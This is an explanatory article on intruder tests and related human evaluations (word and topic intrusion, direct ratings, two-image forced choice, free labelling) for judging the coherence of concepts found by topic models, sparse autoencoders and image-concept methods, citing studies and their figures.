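# Intruder and coherence tests for judging concepts discovered in neural networks

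## Discovered concepts and the question of coherence

An intruder test checks whether people see the members of a group as belonging together. The tester takes several members, adds one item from outside the group, and asks a rater to pick the one that does not fit. If raters find the outside item far more often than they would by guessing, the members share something that people can recognize.

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use methods that extract thousands of candidate concepts from a trained network, such as clusters of image fragments, directions in the network's internal activity, or entries in a learned dictionary. Nobody chose these concepts in advance or wrote down what they stand for, and some may not stand for anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore test the concepts for coherence, the degree to which the inputs that activate a concept share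 something a rater can recognise.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of layers. For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers, called its activations, from the previous layer's list. At each layer, a language model computes a list for every token (a word or a piece of a word), and many image models compute one for every patch (a small square of the picture). Each position in the list is a neuron. A neuron fires when its number for an input is well above zero.

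The obvious way to find out what a network has learned is to see what makes each neuron fire. This sometimes works, but often a neuron fires for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes a single neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single theme is called monosemantic.

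There are two main, compatible explanations. The simpler one is that the network's units of meaning need not line up with its neurons. Suppose a layer with two neurons records whether a text is French and whether it contains a number. Each neuron could record one property. Alternatively, the layer could record "French" by raising both neurons, and "number" by raising one and lowering the other. No information is lost in the second scheme, since the two patterns are still at right angles, but both neurons now react to both properties. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation of this kind to show that polysemantic neurons can result solely from the choice of coordinates.

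The other explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed this based on very small networks. Three features can share two neurons if their directions point 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is active, with strength *t*, a reading along the three directions gives *t*, −*t*/2 and −*t*/2, and discarding the negative values leaves the right answer. When all three are equally active, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as if none were active. The arrangement therefore suits features that seldom occur together. Whether large language models work this way is still unsettled. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call superposition a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they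 can also arise when a layer has enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Under either explanation, a single neuron is often the wrong thing to look at, and a direction in activation space that draws on many neurons may be better.

### Finding concepts without labels

A researcher who knows what to look for, such as French text, can collect labelled examples and train a small classifier to find it in a network's activations. This approach finds only what someone thought of beforehand. Unsupervised methods sort the activations without labels, and researchers interpret the results afterwards. In intruder tests, a concept is one of these results, a candidate unit of meaning.

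*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced ACE, a procedure that uses clustering to find concepts in image classifiers. ACE takes a set of photographs of one class, such as police vans, and cuts each photograph into segments at three resolutions, so that some segments show a texture and others a whole wheel. It feeds every segment through the network, records the activations at one layer, and groups segments whose activations are close together. It then discards segments that are far from the rest of their group. Asphalt should form a cluster because it appears in nearly every picture of a police van, while a patch of grass that appears in only one picture should not.

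Matrix factorisation allows an input to contain several concepts at once. It arranges the activations of many inputs as the rows of a table *A* and finds two smaller or simpler tables, *Z* and *D*, such that *A* ≈ *ZD*. Each row of *D* is a direction in activation space, and each row of *Z* lists how much of each direction goes into one input. Principal component analysis requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, so there cannot be more of them than neurons. Non-negative matrix factorisation forbids negative numbers, so every activation is a sum of parts with nothing subtracted. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) show in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* that clustering fits the same formula if each row of *Z* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

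Most recent work on discovering concepts in language models uses the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network that learns to rebuild the activations of the network being studied. It turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z* = σ(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are learned and σ is a function that sets many of the entries to zero. It then rebuilds the activation as *ĥ* = *Dz* + *c*. In the classic version, training minimizes ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the second penalizes activity in *z*, so that only a few entries are active on any one input. Many newer versions instead keep only the *k* largest entries. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, trained autoencoders with about 32,000 entries, of which 32 could be active at a time.

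Each entry of *z*, together with its direction in *D*, is a dictionary feature. Many papers use the word "latent" instead. Shi and colleagues prefer that word with good reason, since it remains to be shown whether a dictionary entry matches a feature of the network. The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so having 32,000 entries is not evidence that the network has 32,000 features.

Researchers hope that dictionary features will be monosemantic where neurons are not, but nothing in the training objective rewards a theme that people can recognise. A feature that combined recipes with tax law would do just as well if it rebuilt the activations as accurately with as few active entries. Rocchi and colleagues add that many different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well, and that the reconstruction error does not show which of them is meaningful. Developers also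 cannot check the features against a correct answer because, as Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, the true features of a language model are unknown. They must rely on indirect measures, and the most natural is to look at what activates a feature.

### Reading exemplars

An exemplar is an input, or part of one, that a researcher shows to raters because it activates the concept. For an image model it may be a patch or a segment. For a language model it is usually a short passage in which the activating tokens are marked, since a reader of thirty words could not otherwise tell which of them mattered. With a dictionary feature every exemplar also has an activation strength, the value of that feature's entry in *z*. (A plain cluster has no such value, though distance from the cluster's centre can play a similar part.)

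Suppose a feature fires on 20,000 passages in a large text collection. Sorting these passages by activation strength and dividing them equally into ten groups gives activation deciles of 2,000 passages each. A researcher might skim about twenty of the strongest passages, or 0.1% of the 20,000.

Here are the five strongest passages for an invented feature, with the activating word in italics:

1. Simmer the lentils until *tender*, then add salt.
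2. Keep stirring until the sauce *thickens*.
3. Leave the dough alone until it *doubles*.
4. Whisk the egg whites until *stiff*.
5. Roast the peppers until they *soften*.

At least three labels fit all five passages. Most people would write "cooking instructions", but the feature might fire on the end point of any process, in which case "sand the board until smooth" would also activate it. Or it might fire on words for a change in texture or size, with or without "until". More passages from the same recipe site would not help choose between these labels, but a passage on which they disagree would. For example, "Add two cups of flour" is a cooking instruction without an end point, so if the feature does not fire on it, the first label is wrong. The list above has no such passages because it includes only those on which the feature fired.

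Readers also stretch a theme to fit the passages. If the last two passages were replaced with "the glacier retreats a little each summer" and "her accent faded after a year abroad", the label "cooking" would no longer fit, but readers would quickly think of "gradual change". That label may be right, or it may be so broad that it would cover five passages drawn at random, and the reader cannot tell which from the list alone. The choice of text can also mislead. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a paper on an early language model, describes how the sentences that activate a neuron most strongly can suggest one meaning in one collection of text and a quite different meaning in another, with each looking convincing on its own.

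Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, had already made a general objection to this way of working. They accepted intuitions from individual examples as a starting point, but wanted researchers to develop them into hypotheses that could turn out false. Scoring the exemplars instead of just describing them partly meets this standard. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), for example, uses a rubric to grade features of an image model from 1 to 10 on seven rows of pictures. A 10 means every row fits one clear concept, a 4 or 5 means about half the rows share a concept or there are two groups of similar size, and a 1 means the rows have nothing in common. The rubric correctly treats monosemanticity as a matter of degree. But the grade is still an impression, and a rater who is good at inventing themes will give high grades.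 An intruder trial, by contrast, has a right answer that the rater does not know.

### Coherence, description and prediction

"Is this feature interpretable?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

One question is whether the exemplars belong together. Ghorbani and colleagues defined coherency as examples of a concept resembling each other and differing from examples of other concepts. Another is whether people can put the common theme into words, preferably words that others would also choose. The last is whether a person or language model given only that description can predict which new inputs will activate the feature. A 2024 EleutherAI post on explaining features automatically treated a description as a classifier that can be too broad or too narrow. For the feature above, "cooking instructions" is too broad because it includes passages that don't activate the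 feature, while "eggs whisked until stiff" is too narrow because it excludes most of the passages that do. The detection and fuzzing scores common in work on language models test descriptions in this way.

A concept may be coherent but hard to describe. People can often tell that a piece of music or a patch of brushwork does not belong with the others long before they can say why. A concept may also be easy to describe and predict without looking coherent, so coherence is not simply a weaker requirement than prediction. EleutherAI's post discusses features that fire according to a token's position in the text, whatever the token is. "Fires near the start of the document" could describe such a feature perfectly and give excellent predictions, yet the exemplars, shown side by side without their documents, would look like a random handful of words.

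Intruder tests measure only coherence. If "the court adjourned at noon" replaced the fifth passage for the recipe feature, any rater would spot it, whether she thought the other four were about cooking, end points or texture. Her success would be evidence that the four belong together, but not that any of the three labels is correct, since she never had to choose one.

Paulo and Belrose, of EleutherAI, argue that scores based on descriptions mix up the quality of a feature with the quality of the process used to describe it and apply the description. Researchers must choose how many exemplars the describing model sees and of what kind, how to prompt it, whether it may reason before answering, and whether it should produce a phrase or a paragraph. A second model then applies the description, so a low score may be due to the feature, the description or the second model. Paulo and Belrose also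 reject the assumption that a feature must have a meaning that can be stated briefly. They define a feature as interpretable if a person can tell activating from non-activating examples, with no explanation needed.

That seems right for measurement, but someone who wants to search a dictionary for features related to fraud, or explain to a third party why a model gave a certain answer, will eventually need a description in words, which a high coherence score does not provide. Testing coherence without words also still relies on human judgment. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and allow that some concepts in a network may have no natural human description. If raters can neither name nor see what the examples of such a concept have in common, they will miss the intruder, and the concept will get the same score as a random set of examples.

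## Word intrusion in topic models

The intruder test in its present form comes from researchers who modelled collections of text long before sparse autoencoders. An unsupervised method gave them lists of words that seemed to belong together but, like researchers who use sparse autoencoders, they had no correct answers to check the lists against.

A topic model is a statistical model of a document collection. It represents each topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document as a mixture of topics. The researcher chooses the number of topics, and an algorithm estimates the topics and mixtures from which words occur in which documents. A topic covers thousands of words, so people interpret it by looking at the few most probable ones. In *Reading Tea Leaves*, Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) fitted a fifty-topic model to New York Times articles.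 The most probable words included "computer", "technology" and "internet" in one topic, and "play", "film" and "theater" in another. An article about downloading films would be a mixture of both topics.

At the time, researchers mostly judged topic models by held-out likelihood. They fitted a model to most of the documents and measured how probable it made the words in the rest. This tests prediction but does not examine the topics. Most papers showed a few example topics or just asserted that the topics were meaningful. Chang and colleagues devised two tasks to measure whether they were.

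### Finding the foreign word

Each word intrusion trial started with the five most probable words from a randomly chosen topic. The sixth word, the intruder, had a low probability in that topic, so that it was unlikely to share the topic's meaning, and a high probability in some other topic, so that raters could not reject it merely for being rare. A rater saw the six words in shuffled order and was asked to choose the one that did not belong, going by meaning rather than spelling or grammar.

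In *dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow*, most people see at once that "apple" is the intruder. In *car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue, Zaire*, they have nothing to go on and will usually guess. The score for one topic is

MP = (1/*S*) Σₛ 1(*i*ₛ = ω)

where *S* is the number of raters, *i*ₛ is the word that rater *s* chose, ω is the planted intruder, and 1(·) equals 1 if the two match and 0 if they do not. If seven of eight raters find the intruder, the score is 0.875. Guessing gives one in six, or about 0.17.

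Chang and colleagues called this score model precision, which is an unfortunate name. In detection work, precision is the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly, and a detector may flag many items or none. Here every rater flags exactly one word per trial, and the score is the share of raters who choose correctly. "Intrusion score" is a clearer name for this measure of rater accuracy.

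A low score doesn't always mean that raters guessed. One New York Times topic had "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis" among its top words. Seven of the eight raters chose "taxis", so at most one found the real intruder. The topic scored below chance because of this one word, though the other four fit together well.

### Finding the foreign topic

A model can have sensible topics and still assign them to the wrong documents. For their second task, topic intrusion, Chang and colleagues showed raters a document's title and first few sentences, along with four topics, each shown as its eight most probable words. Three were the document's highest-weight topics, and the fourth was an intruder drawn at random from its low-weight topics. Raters chose the topic that did not fit the document.

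The score, topic log odds, penalises a wrong choice more heavily the more weight the model had given to the chosen topic:

TLO = (1/*S*) Σₛ [log θ(*j*\*) − log θ(*j*ₛ)]

Here θ(*j*) is the weight of topic *j* in the document, *j*\* is the intruder and *j*ₛ is the topic that rater *s* chose. Suppose the three genuine topics have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and the intruder has 0.01. A rater who finds the intruder contributes 0. Picking the topic with weight 0.1 contributes log(0.01/0.1), or −2.30 in natural logarithms, and picking the main topic contributes −3.91. If six raters find the intruder and one makes each of these mistakes, the document scores −0.78, where a perfect score is 0. The Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, scored high, while the article "Book" scored low because it covers history, science and commerce.

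Bhatia, Lau and Baldwin (2017), in *An Automatic Approach for Document-level Topic Model Evaluation*, exposed a flaw in this score by deliberately building a model that describes documents badly. They clustered words by similarity of meaning to make 100 topics, and gave each document nearly equal weights on all of them. If the intruder's weight is 0.010 and a rater wrongly picks a topic with weight 0.011, the penalty is only about −0.1, so even random choices give a nearly perfect score. Their results on Associated Press news articles were as follows.

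| Model | Share of raters who found the intruding topic | Topic log odds |
|---|---|---|
| LDA (a standard topic model) | 0.84 | −0.78 |
| CTM (lets topics correlate) | 0.64 | −1.04 |
| HCA (LDA adapted to repeated words) | 0.60 | −2.09 |
| NTM (a neural topic model) | 0.26 | −7.16 |
| Word clusters | 0.39 | −0.12 |

The word clusters rank first by a wide margin on log odds, but fourth of five on accuracy, where guessing gives 0.25. Bhatia and colleagues concluded that accuracy is the more robust score. They also asked people to rate each model's main topic for a document directly, and the results broadly agreed with accuracy.

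The word clusters also had the highest coherence of the five models on an automated measure based on how often words occur together. One cluster included "river", "creek", "lake", "dam" and "tributary". These words clearly belong together, but the model was poor at matching topics to documents. Word intrusion could not have revealed this, so Chang and colleagues were right to keep the two tasks separate.

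### Better prediction, worse topics

Chang and colleagues compared three topic models. Probabilistic latent semantic indexing (pLSI) estimates a separate topic mixture for each document without assuming a distribution over mixtures. Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) assumes a distribution in which topics are nearly independent. The correlated topic model (CTM) allows topics to be correlated, so a document about genetics, for example, can be more likely to also cover medicine.

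They fitted each kind of model to two collections, 8,447 New York Times articles from 1987 to 2007 and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, using 50, 100 and 150 topics. They removed very common words and words that occurred in fewer than five documents, and they also removed proper nouns because early raters had needed too much encyclopedic knowledge to do the task. The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Eight workers did each job, which had ten trials and paid 7 to 15 cents.

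CTM was generally the best predictor. It had the highest held-out likelihood in three of the six comparisons, and in five of the six it gave the best average rank to the words that appeared in unseen documents. But its topics did worst with the human raters, while LDA's did best on word intrusion in most cases. Higher likelihood also tended to go with lower intrusion scores as the number of topics changed. Chang and colleagues inferred that models that predicted better often had less interpretable topics, perhaps because topics become too fine-grained to be useful to people as their number grows.

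This is good evidence against using likelihood as a stand-in for meaning, but weaker evidence for a general trade-off between the two. The differences in prediction were small. CTM's largest lead over LDA, in the 150-topic models of Wikipedia, was about 4% more probability for the typical unseen word. There were also only three data points per collection for each kind of model, one for each number of topics. Chang and colleagues suggested that the test may have put CTM at a disadvantage, since the intruder for one of its topics could come from a closely correlated topic. If so, some of CTM's low score reflects harder trials rather than worse topics.

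### Asking for a rating instead

Another way to evaluate topics is to ask people to rate them directly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Topic Coherence*, Newman, Lau and colleagues (2010) did this with 237 topics learned from news articles and books. Nine raters saw the ten most probable words of each topic and scored it from 1 ("useless") to 3 ("useful"). According to the instructions, a topic was useful if a rater could imagine using it to search for documents on a subject, and easily thinking of a short label for it was a sign of usefulness. All nine raters gave 3 to the topic beginning "space, earth, moon, science, scientist" and 1 to the one beginning "dog, moment, hand, face, love".

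The raters agreed well. When Newman and colleagues compared each rater's scores with the median of the others', the average rank correlation was 0.79 for news and 0.82 for books, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. A rating is also easier to set up than an intrusion trial, since nobody has to choose an intruder. However, a rating has no right answer, and these instructions combined coherence with ease of labelling, which an intrusion trial does not test.

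Lau, Newman and Baldwin (2014), in *Machine Reading Tea Leaves*, tested whether word intrusion and direct ratings agree. They took the topics from the 2009 study, removed the intruders, and collected about eight ratings per topic on the three-point scale. When they averaged scores across each model's topics, ratings and intrusion scores correlated at 0.900 for Wikipedia and 0.915 for news. For individual topics, the correlations were 0.665 and 0.641.

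Some of that drop is noise. When the raters of the intrusion task were split into two random groups, the groups' scores for the same topics correlated at only about 0.75, so scores from a different task could hardly have correlated with them much better. But some of the drop is systematic, as one topic from Wikipedia shows. It scored 0.94 out of 1 for rated coherence but only 0.25 for intrusion. Raters in the intrusion task saw the words *business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder*, and many picked "loch", which was one of the topic's own top words. The people who rated the topic directly also saw "loch", but one unrelated word in a list about business did not lower their ratings much.

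An intrusion score therefore depends heavily on the worst of the top words, while a rating reflects the general impression. Ratings are good enough for choosing topic headings for a digital library, where an unrelated word such as "loch" in a topic about shareholders is tolerable. The intrusion score is probably the better test of a claim that a topic stands for a single idea.

The two methods can also disagree in the other direction. Raters gave the topic shown as *choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist* only 0.14 for coherence, yet its intrusion score was 1.00. Lau and colleagues attribute such cases to an intruder that is very different from the other words, here presumably "unionist". This kind of disagreement is more troubling because a topic that people found barely coherent got a perfect score.

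These errors largely average out over a whole model, so either method can be used to choose between two models with a hundred topics each. They matter much more when judging whether a particular topic is coherent.

### Specialist text

Most tests of the method used news and Wikipedia, which almost any adult can read. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16,917 articles published between 1931 and 2017 in eight philosophy of science journals. They fitted six kinds of topic model, each with about 10, 25 and 50 topics, for a total of 18 models. Their raters were ten philosophy undergraduates with training in the field, five for each of two tasks.

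Each word intrusion trial had four of a topic's top words and one intruder, so random guessing would be right one time in five. The intruder came from the lower half of the topic's word ranking and the top tenth of another topic's, and it matched the top words in frequency so that raters could not use frequency as a clue. Over 330 trials and 1,650 answers, the raters reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.688. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance would produce. By a common convention, 0.688 counts as substantial agreement.

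The human intrusion results disagreed with the automated coherence scores. Top2Vec groups documents by numerical representations of their content and describes each group by the words closest to its centre. It had the highest automated coherence of the six models at every size but the lowest intrusion score, 0.693. BERTopic, which also groups documents this way but describes each group by its most characteristic words, had the second-lowest automated coherence and the highest intrusion score, 0.900. Hoyle and colleagues had questioned in 2021 whether such metrics consistently track human judgment.

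Prouteau and colleagues also checked whether some models had received easier intruders. Trials were harder when the intruder was closer in meaning to the top words, but the correlation was weak (−0.145), and correcting for it did not change the ranking of the six methods. The confidence intervals for individual models were wide, so the researchers rightly drew no strong conclusions about how the number of topics affects coherence.

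Their other task, Topic Word Mixing, tests whether a model's topics are distinct from one another, which word intrusion does not measure. A model might produce fifty coherent topics, ten of them about the same thing. In each trial, a rater sees eight words and says whether they come from one topic or two. Half the trials show the top eight words of a single topic, and the other half show the top four words from each of two topics. The two topics are always among the model's most similar pairs, because unrelated topics such as physics and ethics would be too easy to tell apart. Four of the eight words are in bold, so that the rater does not have to sort the words into groups before judging whether the groups differ. In a mixed trial the bold words are those of one topic, and in a single-topic trial they are a random half.

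Top2Vec's topics were the most distinct on the mixing task, with an F1 score of 0.800 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). They were also the most diverse on an automated measure, the number of different top words divided by the total number listed, but the least coherent on the intrusion task. Prouteau and colleagues suspect that the mixing task also picks up some coherence, since a rater will struggle to see two themes in words that have none. That is plausible, but it does not fit well with Top2Vec's results. Raters also agreed much less on mixing than on intrusion, with a kappa of only 0.270.

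### What the task takes for granted

Word intrusion judges a topic by its top words alone. In the New York Times models, raters saw five words from each topic, out of a vocabulary of 8,269. *Comparing Human Perceived Cluster Characteristics through the Lens of CIPHE* compares keyword-based methods, including word intrusion, with judgments collected through CIPHE, a crowdsourcing tool in which people read sample texts from a group of documents before they score and describe it. Relative to those judgments, the keyword-based methods skewed the interpretation in almost half of the cases.

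One remedy is to show documents instead of words. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people's conversations with chatbots, used five conversation summaries drawn at random from each topic and one from another topic. Annotators found the intruder in 93.3% to 97.6% of trials. Because the summaries are drawn at random, the test can include a topic's ordinary members as well as its best ones. But an intruder from an unrelated topic may be very easy to spot, and scores so close to the maximum make it hard to distinguish good topics from excellent ones.

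The task also needs an intruder that clearly doesn't belong, but the rules for choosing one rely on the model's probabilities, and a word can be improbable in a topic and still fit its meaning. Lau and colleagues found that one Wikipedia topic, with "census", "ethnic", "female", "male" and "population", was given "village" as its intruder. The topic scored 0.92 for rated coherence but 0.25 for intrusion. Raters could miss "village" without misunderstanding the topic, because the word fits with the others.

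Raters must also know the words in the sense the topic uses. Chang and colleagues found that topics whose words have many dictionary senses tended to score lower. One of the topics that all nine of Newman's raters called useless contained "adv", "ppr", "sax" and "genus", which look like abbreviations and terms from an old dictionary. A lexicographer might have recognised the topic. Newman and colleagues note that such topics are stable patterns in the text, not accidents of the model.

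Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Objectifying the Subjective*, reject the assumption that a topic has one neutral reading. For example, a reader who knows formal semantics may interpret a topic containing "logic", "quantum", "formal", "automata" and "proof" differently from one who knows quantum physics. They asked people to label topics and explain their reasoning, and found that readers start from a few salient words and adjust their interpretation from there. They argue that intrusion tests measure only whether a topic's words fit together, not whether a reader can work out what situation the words describe. They point to two topics from a survey on immigration that share five words, including "deport" and "time". The survey's researchers labelled one as a short time in jail followed by deportation, and the other as deportation without prison. Raters could find the intruder in both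 topics every time without noticing that difference.

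## Task formats for network concepts

An intruder trial needs only a few items that activate a concept and one that does not, so researchers could adapt the test from topics to neural networks with few changes. Instead of a topic's top words, raters saw words with high values on one dimension of a word vector, pieces of photographs, or passages of text. Some researchers also changed the question, asking raters which of two new images activates a concept, or what they would name the concept. Raters have to work out different things in each format, so scores are hard to compare across formats.

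### Words on one dimension

A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents a word. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Each position in the list is a dimension, and the natural way to interpret a dimension is to look at the words with the highest values on it, as people do with the most probable words of a topic. The results are often hard to interpret. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017) looked up "remote" in word2vec, a widely used set of word vectors. One of the strongest dimensions for "remote" had the top words "microsoft", "sr", "malaysia", "jan" and "cruisers".

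They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the vectors, several years before the method became common in work on language models. It turned each list of 300 numbers into a list of 1,000 numbers between 0 and 1. The training penalised bad reconstruction, dimensions that were too active on average across the vocabulary, and values far from both 0 and 1. In the new vectors, two of the strong dimensions for "remote" fit different senses of the word. One had "villages", "hamlet" and "huts" among its top words, and the other had "button", "click" and "keyboard".

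For the human test, Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 of the 1,000 dimensions and recruited raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed four of a dimension's top words and one random intruder, so a guess would be right one time in five. Raters found the vectors from the new autoencoder, SPINE, much more interpretable than the originals. SPINE also did better than SPOWV, an earlier sparse method, but some of that advantage may come from how the settings were chosen. Subramanian and colleagues chose SPINE's settings using an automatic coherence score that tracks human judgments of topics, while SPOWV's developers chose theirs by performance on a word similarity task.

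An intruder trial gives the rater very little information. *SEMIE* (2021), a paper on word vectors for small specialist text collections, includes a trial with the words "hyundai", "crumbled", "spectra", "suzuki" and "kia", where the intruder was "crumbled". Kia sold a car called the Spectra, but a rater who does not know this sees three car makers and two unrelated words, and can only guess which of the two is the intruder. Three judges answered each of the study's 1,800 trials, which reduces careless errors but does not help if none of the three knows the car.

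*From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) describes a variant in which raters mark every word −, ± or + instead of picking one intruder. One French trial had the words "suffrage", "urne" (ballot box), "législative" and "colmatage" (sealing). On a sample of 200 dimensions, SPINE and a newer method, SINr-NR, did about equally well. Marking every word lets a rater record doubts about more than one, but leaves no simple chance level to compare the result with.

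### Pieces of photographs

Ghorbani and colleagues gave the test its best-known visual form. Raters saw six image segments, five from one concept and one from elsewhere, and had to pick the one that was conceptually different. After four practice questions, they answered 30 more, half using clusters that ACE had discovered and half using concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. The hand-labelled concepts were a sensible addition because they showed roughly how well raters do when the concept is certainly real.

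Thirty participants found the intruder in 99% of the trials with discovered concepts (14.9 out of 15 on average) and 97% of the trials with hand-labelled ones (14.6 out of 15). The discovered concepts therefore looked at least as coherent as the hand-labelled ones. But participants averaged less than one mistake in each set, so the test was too easy to separate good concepts from very good ones. ACE had also removed outlying segments, which took out many of the items that would confuse a rater.

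In *Uncovering Unique Concept Vectors through Latent Space Decomposition*, Graziani, O'Mahony and colleagues (2023) adapted the test to directions in activation space. A direction doesn't come with segments, so they mapped how strongly each part of a picture activates it and kept only the pixels above the map's 80th percentile. Raters saw four such fragments from one concept and one from another. Thirty participants answered ten questions and were right 88% of the time. The fragments were often small, so a rater could fail because they were hard to recognise, even if the concept was coherent.

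### Passages of text

A language-model feature fires on particular tokens, but often because of the surrounding words, so Paulo and Belrose used passages of 32 tokens instead of single words. They had also found that many features fire on several tokens in a passage, sometimes adjacent ones, which a list of single words would not show.

Each trial tested one feature with five passages. Four were drawn at random from the passages in one of the feature's ten activation deciles. The fifth, the intruder, came from a pool of passages that activate other features but not this one. The rater saw the five as a numbered list and gave the number of the one that did not belong. The rater was not told what the feature was about or whether the passages were strong or weak examples of it.

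In the four activating passages, Paulo and Belrose highlighted the tokens on which the feature fired. The intruder has no such tokens, and leaving it unmarked would give it away at once, so they highlighted random tokens in it. The number of these matched the average number in the activating passages, rounded down. A trial for the invented recipe feature from the start might look like this, though real passages would be longer:

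1. Boil the syrup until it *darkens*.
2. Sand the edge of the board until *smooth*.
3. The museum *opened* a second branch in Leeds.
4. Leave the varnish alone until *dry*.
5. Knead the dough until *elastic*.

The third passage is the intruder, and a rater could spot it with any of several themes in mind.

Requiring the intruder to activate other features adds little, because with 32 features active on every token, practically any passage in the collection activates many of them. The rule mostly excludes passages that activate the feature under test, so the intruder is close to an ordinary passage.

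A feature's score is the share of trials in which the rater finds the intruder, averaged over the deciles. This gives the weakest tenth of a feature's activations as much weight as the strongest tenth, so a feature whose top passages seem fully coherent can still score poorly.

Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, on 105 features from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They completed 10 to 20 trials for most features. They mixed the order of features and deciles because a rater who sees the same feature several times in a row can remember its theme instead of inferring it. Human accuracy averaged 64%, compared with 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Accuracy was higher on the strongest decile.

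The two raters designed the test and know what sparse autoencoders tend to find. Their score of 64% is good evidence that an informed person can see a pattern in most of these features, including many of their weaker activations, but it is much less certain that crowdworkers would do as well.

### Two images and a set of references

In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) task, the rater first sees reference images that show what activates a concept. The rater then sees two new images, one that activates the concept strongly and one that does not, and says which is which. A rater who guesses will be right about half the time.

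Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used this task to test whether feature visualisation, a popular way of explaining image networks, helps people predict what a network will respond to. Feature visualisation generates a synthetic picture that activates part of the network as strongly as possible, and many researchers found these pictures informative. The concepts under test were feature maps, groups of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in a picture.

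Raters were right 82% of the time (±4 points) with synthetic reference images. They were more accurate, faster, and more confident with photographs that strongly activate the same feature map, which were meant only as a simple baseline. Photographs kept this advantage in most layers, for both experts and lay people, and for feature maps picked by hand by researchers or at random. With only one reference image, accuracy with synthetic images fell to 65% (±5 points), and photographs were still better.

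In an odd-one-out trial, one of the five items is misleading and the rater doesn't know which. In 2AFC, all the references are reliable, so the rater can look for a common theme before seeing the new images. But the theme must also apply to images outside the reference set. A rater who decides that the references all show "dogs", when the feature map responds to fur, will do well on dogs but can go wrong when a new image shows a cat. 2AFC therefore comes closer to testing prediction than intrusion does, although it needs no description in words.

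### Labels in the rater's own words

Raters can also name a concept themselves, and the researcher can check whether they use similar words. Ghorbani and colleagues added this task to their study of ACE. Participants first saw two sets of four segments, one from a single concept and one drawn at random from pictures of the same class, and chose the more meaningful set. They chose the real concept 95.6% of the time. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% of participants used the most common word for a concept or a synonym of it, and 77% of descriptions matched one of the two most common words.

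Participants often disagree about how general the label should be. For one concept, 19 of the 30 participants wrote "human" or "person", and 8 wrote "face" or "head". All 27 had probably noticed the same thing, but a strict count of matching words splits them into two groups. Graziani and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants whether they agreed with labels that other participants had written, and found more than 91% agreement on every question. That test is much easier to pass, because someone who would have written "face" will probably accept "person", and many people will accept any label that isn't plainly wrong.

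Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026), in *ConEx*, replaced the count of matching words with a measure of similarity. Fifty-eight participants looked at concepts from image classes, said whether they could recognise each one, and described those they recognised in one or two words. Elisha and colleagues converted the descriptions to word vectors from GloVe, another standard set. For *n* descriptions of one concept, with vectors *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, the score is the average similarity over all pairs:

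(2/(*n*(*n* − 1))) Σᵢ﹤ⱼ cos(*v*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. "Wheel" and "tyre" therefore get partial credit, whereas a count of identical words would give them none. "Hot" and "cold" also get partial credit, because words with opposite meanings tend to occur in similar contexts.

Elisha and colleagues also computed the similarity between descriptions of *different* concepts from the same class. This second number is needed to interpret the first, because all descriptions of police vans will be somewhat alike.

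| Method | Concepts participants recognised | Similarity, same concept | Similarity, different concepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| MCD | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| ConEx | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

MCD, which represents a concept by several directions, has a higher similarity score than ACE, though the gap could be due to chance. But people's descriptions of different concepts are also more alike for MCD, and the last column shows almost no difference between the two methods. For both, two people describing the same concept used only slightly more similar words than two people describing different concepts. These figures exclude any concept a participant could not recognise, which for ACE was half of them.

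ConEx is well ahead, but the format suits it. Its concepts begin as short phrases, such as "yellow beak", so they should be easy to describe with one. GPT-4o, a language model, proposes the phrases for each class. A segmentation model then looks for each phrase in the photographs, and ConEx keeps those that it finds often enough and that cover enough of the object. ACE and MCD start from the network's activations, so their concepts may not have a suitable phrase.

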